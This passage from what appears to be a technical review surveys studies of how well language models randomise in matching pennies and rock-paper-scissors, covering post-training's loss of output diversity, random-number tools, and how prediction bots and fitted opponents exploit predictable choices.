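Newer studies found the same change in other model families, again using random numbers:

- Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, asked models for a random digit with reasoning switched off. Qwen3-8B gave its favourite digit a probability of 66%, and OLMo3-7B-Think gave its favourite 69%. Their base models gave no digit more than 14%.
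- *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) calculated exact probabilities for 15 pairs of base and post-trained models choosing from 30 numbers. Post-training generally concentrated the choices, but the favourite number could change. One base model's likeliest answer was 17, with probability 0.18, while its post-trained version chose 15 with probability 0.99.
- *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested post-trained models from six families. All of them favoured particular numbers, and the paper attributes this to post-training after comparing base and post-trained versions.

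These studies make it unlikely that the effect is limited to Llama. But choosing a number isn't playing against an opponent, and "post-training" covers several procedures with different effects. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the Olmo 3 base model through three training routes and measured how much its answers to the same request differed in meaning. A version trained to reason lost 62% of the base model's diversity during supervised fine-tuning on examples from two other models. A version trained on more varied examples lost only 38% at that stage, then another 23 percentage points during preference optimisation. A third version, trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93% of the diversity.

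Those results fit the narrower explanation that the examples and preferences used in post-training teach a model to settle on one kind of answer. They also show that the effect of supervised fine-tuning isn't always mild, although Tulu-SFT was the least exploitable post-trained model in three of West and Potts' four comparisons.

### Tests of newer models

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and the versions West and Potts tested answered short prompts without reasoning first. Language models have since become far more capable, but tests of randomness published in 2026 still show large errors.

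Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw from 15 probability distributions. When each of 1,000 draws came from a separate request, ten of the 11 models failed the statistical test for every distribution. The models did slightly better when they drew all 1,000 numbers in one reply, with a median pass rate of 7%.

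A model can fail such a test and still lose little in a game. The earlier rock-paper-scissors player with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would usually fail with 1,000 moves, but it loses at most 0.1 a round. Many of the errors Zhao and colleagues found were much larger, though. When the task was to answer 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, seven of the 11 models were off by about 0.3, the same error as always answering 1.

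*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) used a less strict test, with 100 draws for each of 448 problems. The best model, Nemotron 3 Super, passed on 33% of the problems, GPT-5.4 on 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5%. Letting four models reason first raised their pass rates on most of the problems by 0 to 4 percentage points.

Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to protect four servers by inspecting one at a time, choosing each with equal probability because an attacker would adapt. If the models had done so, an attacker that always chose the least-inspected server would have succeeded 75% of the time. Gu and colleagues calculated from the models' choices in 1,024 separate requests that this attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The attacker needs only the record of past inspections, not access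 to the models' probabilities.

When Gu and colleagues listed all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's previous picks, it chose digits more evenly but tended to avoid recent ones, much like the models in Foster's letter-choosing task. West and Potts saw a similar pattern when they asked models for ten random numbers in one reply. The post-trained models' sequences most often contained no repeats, while the base models' sequences most often contained three, as did truly random sequences.

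If a model reasons before it answers, the adversary would have to estimate the move probabilities by sampling complete replies. A few replies may be enough, since Foster's reasoning models often gave the same answer each time they got a particular matching-pennies prompt.

The models can't make random draws themselves, but they can often follow one supplied in the prompt. When Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in the prompt, Qwen3 models with 8 billion or more parameters converted it into choices that passed the same statistical tests. That would protect a model from an opponent that sees only its moves. An adversary that can read the whole prompt, like West and Potts', would also see the random number and could often work out the move from it.

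## An opponent fitted to language models' choices in matching pennies

A few of a language model's past answers to the same prompt can be enough for an opponent to exploit it, even without access to its move probabilities. Foster tested this with six recent models playing a version of matching pennies with uneven prizes. When the models had no source of random numbers, a well-informed opponent earned, on average, between 16% and 56% more than it would in equilibrium. When they had one, the opponent still made a clear profit against four of the six.

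### The game and its equilibrium

One player, Row, chooses Top or Bottom, and the other, Column, chooses Left or Right. Row wants the choices to match (Top with Left, or Bottom with Right), and Column wants them to differ. The base prize is u dollars, and k multiplies Row's prize for matching on Top. Each cell gives Row's earnings and then Column's.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
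| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

The game comes from *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001). In that study, people played a range of games once each, and changing the payoffs could move their choices far from equilibrium.

If Row plays Top with probability p, Column earns (2 − p)u from Left and (1 + p)u from Right. These payoffs must be equal in equilibrium, so p = 1/2 and Column earns 1.5u. If Right earned more, Column would always play it and Row would switch to Bottom, which would make Left better. If Left earned more, Column would always play it and Row would switch to Top, which would make Right better.

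Suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row earns qku + (1 − q)u from Top and qu + 2(1 − q)u from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/k, and Row then earns (2 − 1/k)u.

Each player's equilibrium mix depends on the other player's prizes. When k rises from 2 to 8, Row should still play Top half the time, even though Top looks much more attractive, because Column's prizes haven't changed. Column should cut Left from one half to one eighth.

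### Models, prompts and sample sizes

Foster tested six models. Anyone can download three of them, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the other three, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as paid services. None of the paid models is its company's largest, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems. All six have had post-training, which tends to make models more predictable.

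The prompt described a one-time, simultaneous choice with "another participant" and listed what each player would earn in each of the four outcomes. It didn't mention the equilibrium and included no instruction to randomise or to earn as much as possible. The dollar amounts were hypothetical.

Foster labelled the actions with letters, because familiar names can bias a model's choice. For example, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, a model that was asked 200 times for a random coin flip answered heads 85% of the time. Foster used three pairs of letters (J and F, K and Q, W and Z), assigned each pair to the actions both ways, and listed the actions in both orders, which gives 12 variants.

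Foster gave each model 216 prompts, one for each combination of variant, role, k (2, 4 or 8) and u ($10, $100 or $1,000). Foster collected 40 replies per prompt from each downloadable model (8,640 replies per model) and 10 from each of the others (2,160 per model). Every reply came from a new conversation, so the models had no access to an opponent's moves or their own earlier choices in the game.

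### Choices that follow the model's own prize

The table shows the models' choices when they reasoned before answering, pooled across the 12 variants and three base prizes. Each percentage is based on 1,440 replies for a downloadable model and 360 for any other model.

| Model | Top, k = 4 (%) | Top, k = 8 (%) | Left, k = 4 (%) | Left, k = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
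| Gemma 4 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
| Luna | 97.8 | 97.5 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 63.9 | 98.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

In the Row role at k = 8, every model chose Top in 95 to 99.7% of replies because of the large prize. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96% of people also made the mistake of choosing Top when the prizes had the same proportions.

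Reasoning made two models much more predictable in this role. At k = 8, Qwen3.8 chose Top in 65% of replies when it answered immediately and 99% after reasoning, and Nemotron went from 55% to 97%. Gemma 4 chose Top in 97% of replies even without reasoning. When Nemotron answered immediately, it also chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the action's letter was Z than when it was W.

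Pooling also hides some of the most predictable play. Nemotron's pooled share for Left was close to even, at 47%, but across all its replies as Column, it chose the action listed first in the prompt 95.5% of the time. At k = 2, where both sides should mix evenly, Gemma 4 always chose the first-listed action as Row, and the other five models did so in more than 96% of replies. Every model's pooled share was still near one half.

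### Working out the mix and then choosing one action

The models could often work out the equilibrium. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies from the games with k at 4 or 8, including 48 from Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Haiku. In 45 of those 48, the model calculated the equilibrium correctly, and in all 48 it then argued for a single action. One Gemma 4 reply noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (2024) had already found that models could state the equilibrium of ordinary matching pennies but didn't play it.

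An opponent has a reason to mix in the equilibrium proportions only if the model does too. This is easy to overlook because both actions earn the same against an opponent who mixes that way, so picking either one seems harmless.

In the Column role, the sampled Gemma 4 and Haiku replies that chose Right usually gave its larger equilibrium probability as the reason. That argument always leads to Right, whereas the equilibrium plays Right with probability three quarters or seven eighths. The replies that chose Left argued that both actions earned the same and broke the tie using the players' combined earnings, which are highest for Top and Left. Both models came fairly close to the equilibrium frequencies, but probably because their replies used different arguments, not because of deliberate randomisation.

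Gemini's reasoning was inconsistent between roles. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, so it chose Right. If two copies of Gemini met at k = 8 and played as Gemini did in the test, Row would average 1.01u and Column 1.99u.

### What the fitted opponent earns

Suppose a model in the Row role plays Top 97% of the time. An opponent that always plays Right earns 0.97 × 2u + 0.03 × u = 1.97u. That is 0.47u more than its equilibrium payoff of 1.5u, a gain of about 31%. The opponent could gain at most 33% against any model in this role, by winning every round.

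Foster's opponent chose its action separately for each of the 216 prompts. It used a random half of the model's replies to find the more profitable action, then scored that action on the other half, so that luck in the first half couldn't inflate the result. For the paid models, it had only five replies on which to base its choice. The table gives the average gain as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives bounds on how much an opponent could gain if it knew the exact choice probabilities of a model with access to random numbers.

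| Model | Gain without random numbers (%) | Gain with random numbers (%) | Bounds for an opponent that knows the probabilities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 56.2 (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) | 8.7 to 18.8 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) | 0 to 14.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1 (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) | 6.3 to 16.3 |
| Luna | 23.6 (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) | 0 to 18.5 |
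| Qwen3.8 | 21.5 (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) | 0 to 9.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 15.9 (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) | 0 to 15.5 |

Nemotron's 56% comes mainly from the Column role, where it usually chooses the first-listed action. When that action is Left, an opponent playing Top wins the large prize most of the time. At k = 8 and u = $100, Nemotron chose Left in 91% of the replies where Left was listed first, so an opponent playing Top would earn about 7.4u on average, nearly four times its equilibrium payoff of 1.875u. As Row, Nemotron was about as exploitable as Gemma 4 or Qwen3.8.

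The model can lose much more than the opponent gains, because the game isn't zero-sum when k is above 2. Gemini always played Right as Column at k = 8. The opponent's best reply, Bottom, earns it 2u, only 7% above equilibrium, but leaves Gemini with u instead of 1.5u, a loss of a third. Foster reported only the opponent's gains.

The opponent also knew the exact wording and order of each prompt, which few real opponents would. At k = 2, an opponent that saw only the pooled choices would have found almost nothing to exploit. The fitted opponent also chose its action once, from recorded replies, and didn't adapt during play. The results therefore show how much an opponent can win after it has learned a model's habits. They don't show how quickly an adaptive opponent could learn those habits or whether the model would change its play after losing.

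An opponent could still learn from one copy of a model and profit from another. At k = 8, two replies from the same model to the same Row prompt agreed 90 to 99% of the time, compared with 50% in equilibrium. Foster suggests that this makes a widely used model a more attractive target, but didn't test whether the same patterns appear in other settings.

Foster decided how to measure exploitability after reading the replies, which left more room to choose a method that gave favourable results than a plan fixed in advance would have. This is unlikely to matter much for the gains made when the models had no random numbers, since the models' choices alone imply gains of about that size. It matters more for the smaller gains that remained once the models could draw random numbers.

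### Choosing a mixture and carrying it out

To play a mixed strategy, a model has to choose the right probabilities and then act on them. Foster's letter-choosing task gave the models the probabilities, so it tested only whether they could act on them. When the probabilities were unequal, all six models chose the more likely letter in at least 98% of replies. Many replies described an imaginary draw, but these draws almost never led a model to choose the less likely letter. Such descriptions appeared in 82% of Nemotron's reasoning and 65% of Gemma 4's.

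Foster then offered the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. For example, a model can choose a letter with probability one third by requesting a number and choosing that letter if the number is below 1/3. All six models requested a number in at least 99% of decisions and nearly always followed a rule like this. Their average error across nine target probabilities fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about the error that perfect randomisation would produce by chance.

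In matching pennies, the prompt didn't supply the probabilities, and each model decided for itself whether to request a number. At k = 8, the results varied widely:

| Model | Decisions using the tool (%) | Top with the tool (%) | Left with the tool (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | | 50 | 12.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 99 | 55.0 | 10.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 93 | 52.8 | 30.6 |
| Luna | 85 | 58.3 | 15.6 |
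| Qwen3.8 | 56 | 73.7 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 | 38 | 78.1 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 2 | 99.0 | 9.0 |

Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions at k = 2, but almost never when the large prize made one action look better. So most of the fall in its opponent's gain, from 24% to 11%, came from the games in which Gemma 4 favoured neither action.

Nemotron shows that a model can randomise and still be exploitable. As Column at k = 8, it nearly always requested a number but chose Left 31% of the time instead of 12.5%. An opponent that always played Top would earn about 3.1u, or 68% more than in equilibrium. That one combination of role and prize accounts for most of Nemotron's average of 13.7%. Gemini, also as Column at k = 8, requested 135 numbers but chose Left only once in 360 decisions. If it had used those numbers to play the equilibrium mix, it should have chosen Left about 17 times.

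When Haiku and Luna had the tool, the opponent's gain was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But an opponent that knew their probabilities might still have gained as much as 14% from Haiku and 18% from Luna. The prompt for these tests also added a paragraph describing the tool, and that paragraph may have given the models the idea of randomising. Foster can't separate the effect of that hint from the effect of the numbers.

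Where the right mixture is known, Foster recommends giving the model both the probabilities and the random-number tool. Zhao and colleagues say the usual workaround is to have the model write Python code that draws random numbers. But programmers often set a seed, a starting value that makes a program produce the same "random" numbers each time. Gu and colleagues warn that a model may do the same, and that a new program for every draw uses a lot of computing. Foster's tool avoided the problem with seeds by generating the numbers outside the model and never showing it the seed.

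### Alternation and quotas

Letting a model see its past choices can correct their overall frequency while making the next choice easier to guess. In the ten-decision version of the letter-choosing task, with a target of one half, showing the models their earlier choices reduced the share of one letter from 94% to 55% for Luna and from 74% to 50% for Gemma 4. Five of the six models got close to one half by alternating. The sixth, Nemotron, switched letters between consecutive decisions only 41% of the time and still chose one letter 65% of the time.

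Alternating between two letters can't produce unequal probabilities. For unequal targets, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 instead treated the probability as a quota for how many times to choose a letter in each sequence. When they had to choose a letter with probability one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41. Independent draws would give exactly three in about 12. Across all the unequal targets, both models almost never started a sequence with the less likely letter.

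A quota helps an opponent who keeps count, because once the model has chosen the less likely letter three times, every remaining choice must be the other letter. Even if the model placed those three choices at random among the ten, the opponent could guess about 7.5 of the ten correctly, compared with 6.7 if the choices were independent. With five choices of each letter in random order, the opponent could guess 6.5 correctly, compared with 5 if the choices were independent.

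Haiku, Luna, Gemini and Nemotron mostly kept choosing the likelier letter when the probabilities were unequal, even with the list. Haiku chose the less likely letter in only 5 of 960 decisions, whereas accurate randomisation would have produced about 166.

The letter-choosing task had no opponent, so it can't show whether the models would keep alternating or filling quotas while losing to someone who had noticed these patterns.

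### Copies of a model playing each other

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, found similar patterns in a repeated game. They had copies of four older models play each other for 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies, with every earlier move in the prompt. Player A won when the choices matched, and a win scored +1 and a loss −1. They told the models in the prompt that the equilibrium was an even mix of the two choices, so the models only had to play it.

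When the three larger models (Llama-3 70B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen2.5 72B) each played a copy of themselves at temperature 0, both players alternated between heads and tails in step. Player A won every round in two of the matches and 46 of the 50 rounds in the third. In the first two, its extraction rate was 1 a round, the highest possible, although it was following the same pattern as its opponent. The paper's measure of distance from equilibrium was zero in all three matches because it compares only overall frequencies, and each player chose heads half the time.

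A model can't randomise at temperature 0, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used a temperature of 0.7 for their main tests. The smallest model, Llama-3 8B, still favoured one action when it answered without reasoning. Its average distance from equilibrium over 15 matches was 0.43, the same as if both players had chosen one action about 72% of the time. With reasoning, it chose the two actions more evenly, but that alone doesn't show that its moves became harder to predict.

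The May 2026 version of the paper reported a more extreme case at this temperature. When Qwen2.5-72B reasoned step by step, one copy chose heads 88% of the time and the other chose tails 94% of the time. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suspect that the model was trying to exploit its opponent's past moves. Foster's models also settled on nearly pure strategies after reasoning, but they had no past moves to exploit and mostly followed their own prizes or the order of the options.

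The models were also poor at exploiting obvious patterns. In the temperature-0 match between copies of Llama-3 8B, Player B eventually chose tails every round. Player A could then have won each round by choosing tails too, but it kept losing and finished 48 points behind.

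## Long rock-paper-scissors matches against bots that predict the next move

An opponent that sees only a player's moves can still learn a lot from them over several hundred rounds. Prediction bots count how often the player makes each move in each situation, use those counts to predict the next move, and play the move that beats it. A player who works out what a bot is counting can predict the bot's moves, but this creates a new pattern that another bot could learn.

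### How a prediction bot works

One of the simplest bots tracks how a player changes moves between rounds. The player can stay with the same move, go up to the move that beats it (from rock to paper, paper to scissors or scissors to rock), or go down to the move that loses to it. The bot keeps a count of each choice. In every round it takes four steps:

1. It finds the choice with the highest count, breaking ties at random.
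2. It applies that choice to the player's last move to get a prediction.
3. It plays the move that beats the prediction.
4. It sees what the player did and adds one to the matching count.

Suppose the player has played rock, paper, scissors, scissors and rock. The counts are three for up, one for stay and none for down. The last move was rock, so the bot predicts paper and plays scissors. Against a player that cycles through rock, paper and scissors, this bot wins every round from the third onwards.

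Other bots keep more detailed counts. Wang and colleagues, who compared people with language models, used these eight:

| Bot | What it counts | Number of counts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The player's choice to stay, go up or go down | 3 |
| 9 | The player's move relative to the bot's last move | 3 |
| 10 | The player's move after each of its own moves | 9 |
| 11 | The player's move after each of the bot's moves | 9 |
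| 12 | Stay, up or down after a win, a tie or a loss | 9 |
| 13 | The player's move after each pair of moves by the two sides | 27 |
| 14 | The player's move after each pair of its own last two moves | 27 |
| 15 | Stay, up or down after each combination of the last result and the last change | 27 |

The last three bots can find subtler habits, but they learn more slowly because each divides the match into nine situations. In 300 rounds, each situation comes up about 33 times on average.

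### Predicting the predictor

These bots never randomize their moves on purpose. Unless two counts are tied, past moves determine what they play, so a player who knows the rule can keep the same counts and predict the bot's next move.

The bot that counts stay, up and down predicts whichever has the highest count. If that is up and the player's last move was rock, the bot expects paper and plays scissors, so the player wins by staying with rock. Likewise, the player wins by going down when stay has the highest count, and by going up when down does.

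Each win raises the count of the choice that won, so no choice wins forever. Suppose the counts are 3 for up, 1 for stay and 2 for down. The player stays twice and wins both rounds, which ties stay with up at 3. The bot is now equally likely to predict stay or up, so staying a third time is equally likely to win or lose. Stay then has the highest count, so the player can go down three times with the same results, then up three times, and then start again with stay. In each group of three rounds, the player wins two and breaks even on average in the third, so it earns an average of 2/3 of a point per round.

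This counter-exploitation makes the player predictable to other bots. Starting from rock, the schedule repeats the same nine moves: rock, rock, rock, scissors, paper, rock, paper, scissors, rock. A bot that tracks the player's last two moves learns to predict eight of the nine. It wins those eight rounds and loses the other, so the player loses an average of 7/9 of a point per round.

### Testing a strategy teaches it to the bot

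A player who doesn't know the bot's rule has to experiment, but the bot counts those experiments too, so a strategy can stop working just when the player has the most evidence for it. Suppose "up" has the highest count and "stay" is ten behind. Staying wins the next ten rounds, has an even chance of winning the eleventh, and then loses every round until the player stops staying.

*Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* studied this problem in simulations based on recorded matches between the same bot and 21 people. Each simulation started from the bot's counts after round 100. A selection procedure then tried staying, going up and going down, and its only feedback was whether each round was a win. It either recommended one of these choices for the next round or abstained. A recommendation was correct if the choice still had at least a target chance of winning the next round.

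With a target of 55%, the procedure recommended correctly in 8.81% of simulations with a limit of 80 rounds, but in only 1.55% with a limit of 200. It did worse with the higher limit because its first trial lasted 32 rounds instead of 2, and the bot observed the choice another 32 times during that longer trial. A standard likelihood-ratio test, which assumes a constant chance of winning, recommended correctly in 4.76% of simulations with the 80-round limit and always abstained with the 200-round limit.

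The paper also considers an opponent that deliberately changes its play just before the player starts using the strategy it has tested. If the results alone determine when the player stops testing, an opponent that sees them can predict when the test will end and repair its weakness in time. The paper proves that no such stopping rule is reliable against every opponent of this kind. Its own procedure stops testing when the evidence passes a secret, randomly chosen threshold.

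These results concern choosing a strategy for the next round. In an ordinary match the test rounds also count, so a player could profit from the ten wins even though it could never safely recommend the same choice for an eleventh round. To profit this way, it has to drop a winning choice before it starts to lose, which is much easier if the player knows what the bot is counting.

### A benchmark built from competition programs

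The benchmark from Lanctot and colleagues tests whether a player can beat predictable opponents and avoid becoming predictable itself. Its 43 programs come from two competitions that Darse Billings, a computer poker researcher, ran in the early 2000s. The winners were the most elaborate predictors. Iocaine Powder, which won the first, predicted moves in several ways, such as by finding earlier points in the match that resembled the latest rounds. It derived six strategies from each prediction. For example, if it predicted rock, it could play paper, or it could assume that the opponent expected paper and would play scissors, and so play rock. It tracked how well every strategy would have done so far and used the best. Greenberg, which won the second competition, added more predictors to this design.

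The benchmark gives each player two scores, both in points per 1,000-round match. The first is its average return against the 43 programs. The second is the most that any one of them wins from it, which approximates its exploitability. Lanctot and colleagues subtract the second from the first to get a combined score.

| Player | Average return | Most lost to any program | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
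| Greenberg | 288 | 4 | 285 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 | 250 |
| PopRL, a learning agent | 258 | 11 | 247 |
| Agent based on the language model Chinchilla 70B | 201 | 46 | 155 |
| PhasenBott | 232 | 112 | 121 |
| Even mix of the three moves | 0 | 9 | −9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 | −1,610 |

The two scores can rank players differently. PhasenBott had a higher average return than the Chinchilla agent but lost much more to its worst opponent. Greenberg did well on both scores, so a player can win points from weak opponents without losing much to the other programs in the collection. But its 4-point loss is only a lower bound on its exploitability. If the history determines Greenberg's moves, an opponent running a copy of Greenberg could predict them.

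Most of the programs follow patterns that a general predictor can learn. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network for each program to predict that program's next move from the previous 20 rounds. For the competition entrants, accuracy ranged from 48% to 94%, compared with 33% for random guessing. They then trained one network on matches between 30 of the programs and tested it on matches between the other 13, where it still guessed correctly 55.7% of the time. If the programs had kept playing the same way, an opponent that countered those guesses would have won at least 0.11 points a round, even if it had lost every round it guessed wrong.

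### People and language models against 15 bots

Wang and colleagues used a smaller set of bots from an experiment by Brockbank and Vul in which 411 people played 300-round matches. Seven of the 15 bots are fixed adversaries. In 90% of rounds, each follows a simple rule, such as copying the player's last move or playing the move that beats its own last move. Two of the harder ones base their next move on whether they won, tied or lost, and the hardest also uses how it last changed moves. The other eight are the prediction bots in the table above.

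The language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and gpt-oss-120B (an open model from OpenAI) each played 20 matches against every bot, making 90,000 choices per model. The models could reason before each move, and every prompt contained the full record of the match so far.

People and models won well over a third of their rounds against the fixed-rule bots with simple rules. The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people, but less often than a player who knew the bots' rules would have. Against the hardest bot, every player won about as often as random choices would have. People and gpt-oss-120B also did no better than chance against the two next-hardest bots, but the other three models did.

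The stronger models did better than people mainly because they learned to win at a high rate earlier in the match. People eventually reached a similar win rate. gpt-oss-120B's win rate fell as the match went on, and Wang and colleagues suspect that it couldn't make good use of a long history.

All players generally won less often against the prediction bots. The Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people against all eight of these bots. Against the two hardest, these three models won only slightly more than a third of their rounds, while people and gpt-oss-120B won less than a third.

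Win rates alone can't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the hardest bots did not exploit the stronger models, because they don't separate losses from ties. A model that wins 34% of its rounds could lose 30% or 40% of them, depending on the number of ties. On the usual scale of +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, it would average +0.04 a round in the first case and −0.06 in the second.

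A positive score in this experiment doesn't mean that a player won more rounds than it lost, because a win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who wins 30% of rounds and loses 50% would average 0.4 points a round. Wins minus losses is the useful figure for comparison with the zero-sum game.

Even if the stronger models broke even, they missed most of the possible winnings. A player who knew a prediction bot's rule could win far more than half of the rounds, as the schedule against the simplest bot shows.

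The comparison with people also favours the models in one respect, because the models received the full written history before each move, while people saw each result as it happened and had to remember earlier ones. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from having a better record, not from better reasoning about the opponent. The experimenters also told people that each bot's strategy was fixed, but prompted the models to consider the opponent's strategy.

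Still, these models did much better than earlier ones. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which GPT-3.5 did no better than random play in ten-round matches against bots, and GPT-4 did worse than people.

### What the fitted programs suggest

Wang and colleagues studied how the players chose their moves using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score well. Each program had to predict a player's next move from the match so far, and shorter, simpler programs scored higher. For people and for each language model, the researchers then picked the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

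All five programs had two parts. The first learned which moves had paid off, and the second forecast the opponent's next move and favoured the move that would beat it. The forecasts used different amounts of history:

| Player | What the fitted program used to forecast the opponent's move |
|---|---|
| People | How often the opponent had played each move |
| gpt-oss-120B | How often the opponent had played each move |
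| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | What the opponent had played after each of its own moves |
| GPT-5.1 | What the opponent had played after each pair of its own moves |

A forecast based only on how often each move has been played can't detect a cycle through the three moves, but the Gemini programs' forecast would find it quickly. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains why the stronger models exploited more bots than people did.

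The programs also differed in how they learned from each round. Those fitted to language models updated the value of all three moves, using what each would have earned, while the program fitted to people updated only the move it had played. Learning about three moves at once could explain why the models found patterns sooner, especially against bots that respond to the result of the last round. The part that learns payoffs takes that result into account in every program except gpt-oss-120B's, whereas a forecast based only on the bot's own moves does not.

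None of the five programs accounted for the possibility that the opponent might be predicting the player's moves. They would exploit an opponent that follows a fixed rule but, unlike the earlier schedule, would not calculate which move a prediction bot would predict. This is consistent with the low win rates against the hardest prediction bots.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted programs describe behaviour and may not match how a model or a person actually decides. The human program was also fitted to hundreds of people at once, so it could look simpler than any individual's strategy if different people tracked different patterns.

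### When a model doesn't act on what it has seen

To adapt to an opponent, a model has to find the pattern in past rounds, update its estimate as new rounds arrive and choose a move that fits the estimate. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, examined these steps separately in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

In one set of experiments, the models played repeated two-move games against an opponent that chose each move at random with the same fixed probabilities. The prompt listed the payoffs and all past moves. Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a model's internal activations, to recover those probabilities, and called its output the model's internal belief. The probe's estimates were usually more accurate than those the models gave when asked.

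The models often failed to choose the move that the probe's estimates favoured. In about 95% of games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more on average than the model's own play. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible result, and that best response would have closed 96% of the remaining gap. A bias towards particular action letters explains part of the models' poor play. Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed their choices but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

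The word "belief" may overstate what the probe found here. A simple formula applied to the past moves estimated this opponent's strategy almost as well, so the probe may mostly have recovered a count of moves. Either way, a player that responded to those counts would have done better than the model.

The models also became slower to update. In a related game, the opponent was one of two types with known strategies, so the researchers could calculate how much each new move should change the estimate. At first, the changes in the models' internal estimates matched the calculated changes fairly well. By round 10, the correlation between the two had fallen to less than half its initial value, and Llama's estimates changed too little in response to new moves. The probe recovered the opponent's first and latest moves much more easily than those in the middle of the match.

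A player who updates slowly would lose many rounds against a prediction bot. In the schedule that beats the simplest bot, the right choice changes every three rounds. A player who keeps making the old choice loses every round once that choice has the highest count. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that an adversary could also exploit the uneven memory by setting a pattern early, breaking it in the middle rounds and returning to it near the end. They did not test this, and their opponents in these games never adapted.

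Sobotka and colleagues prompted the models to reply with only an action letter, so the results are weaker evidence about models that reason at length before each move. The results suggest a possible explanation for gpt-oss-120B's decline over 300 rounds but are not direct evidence for it, because the researchers tested a smaller model from the same family in different games.

### Randomising without seeing the history

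A player can avoid these problems by not trying to predict the opponent. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes prompting a model to write a random string and then use it to make its choice. For example, a model might write "q7Kd". The ASCII codes of those characters are 113, 55, 75 and 100, which add up to 343. Dividing by 3 leaves a remainder of 1. If 0 stands for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors, the model plays paper.

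Models are biased when they write random characters too, but adding many characters together reduces the bias. Suppose each character is independent, and the remainder it gives when divided by 3 is at most a distance d from an even mix. The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. For a string of n characters, Misaki and Akiba's result gives:

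distance of the final choice from an even mix ≤ (√2 / 2) × (2d)ⁿ

If d is 0.25, each character is heavily biased, but after ten characters the final choice is within 0.0007 of an even mix. The bound is useful only when d is below one half. In text from a language model, each character depends on the ones before it, so Misaki and Akiba also prove a result for correlated characters, using a more complicated way of turning the string into a choice.

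The method can fail if a model uses only part of the string, such as a first character that is nearly always the same, or if it makes arithmetic mistakes. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters carried it out less reliably. A tool that supplies random numbers avoids both problems.

Misaki and Akiba tested the string prompt in 100-round matches against ten strong rock-paper-scissors bots from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The bots had the full history of both sides' moves, but the model had none. The model's average score with this prompt was close to zero. It scored lower when it was only told to choose randomly, and it lost consistently when it could choose by any method.

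Hiding the history made the model's task simpler. Its mixed strategy was the same in every round, so it couldn't alternate, fill quotas or react to a loss, as models in other experiments did when they saw their earlier choices. No one has tested whether it would keep randomising if it could see the history. A 100-round match is also too short to reveal a small bias, because luck alone gives the score of a player who mixes evenly a standard deviation of about 8 points.

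The string prompt led to draws against strong bots, but a model that can't see the history also can't detect and exploit a weak opponent.

### Deciding when to randomise

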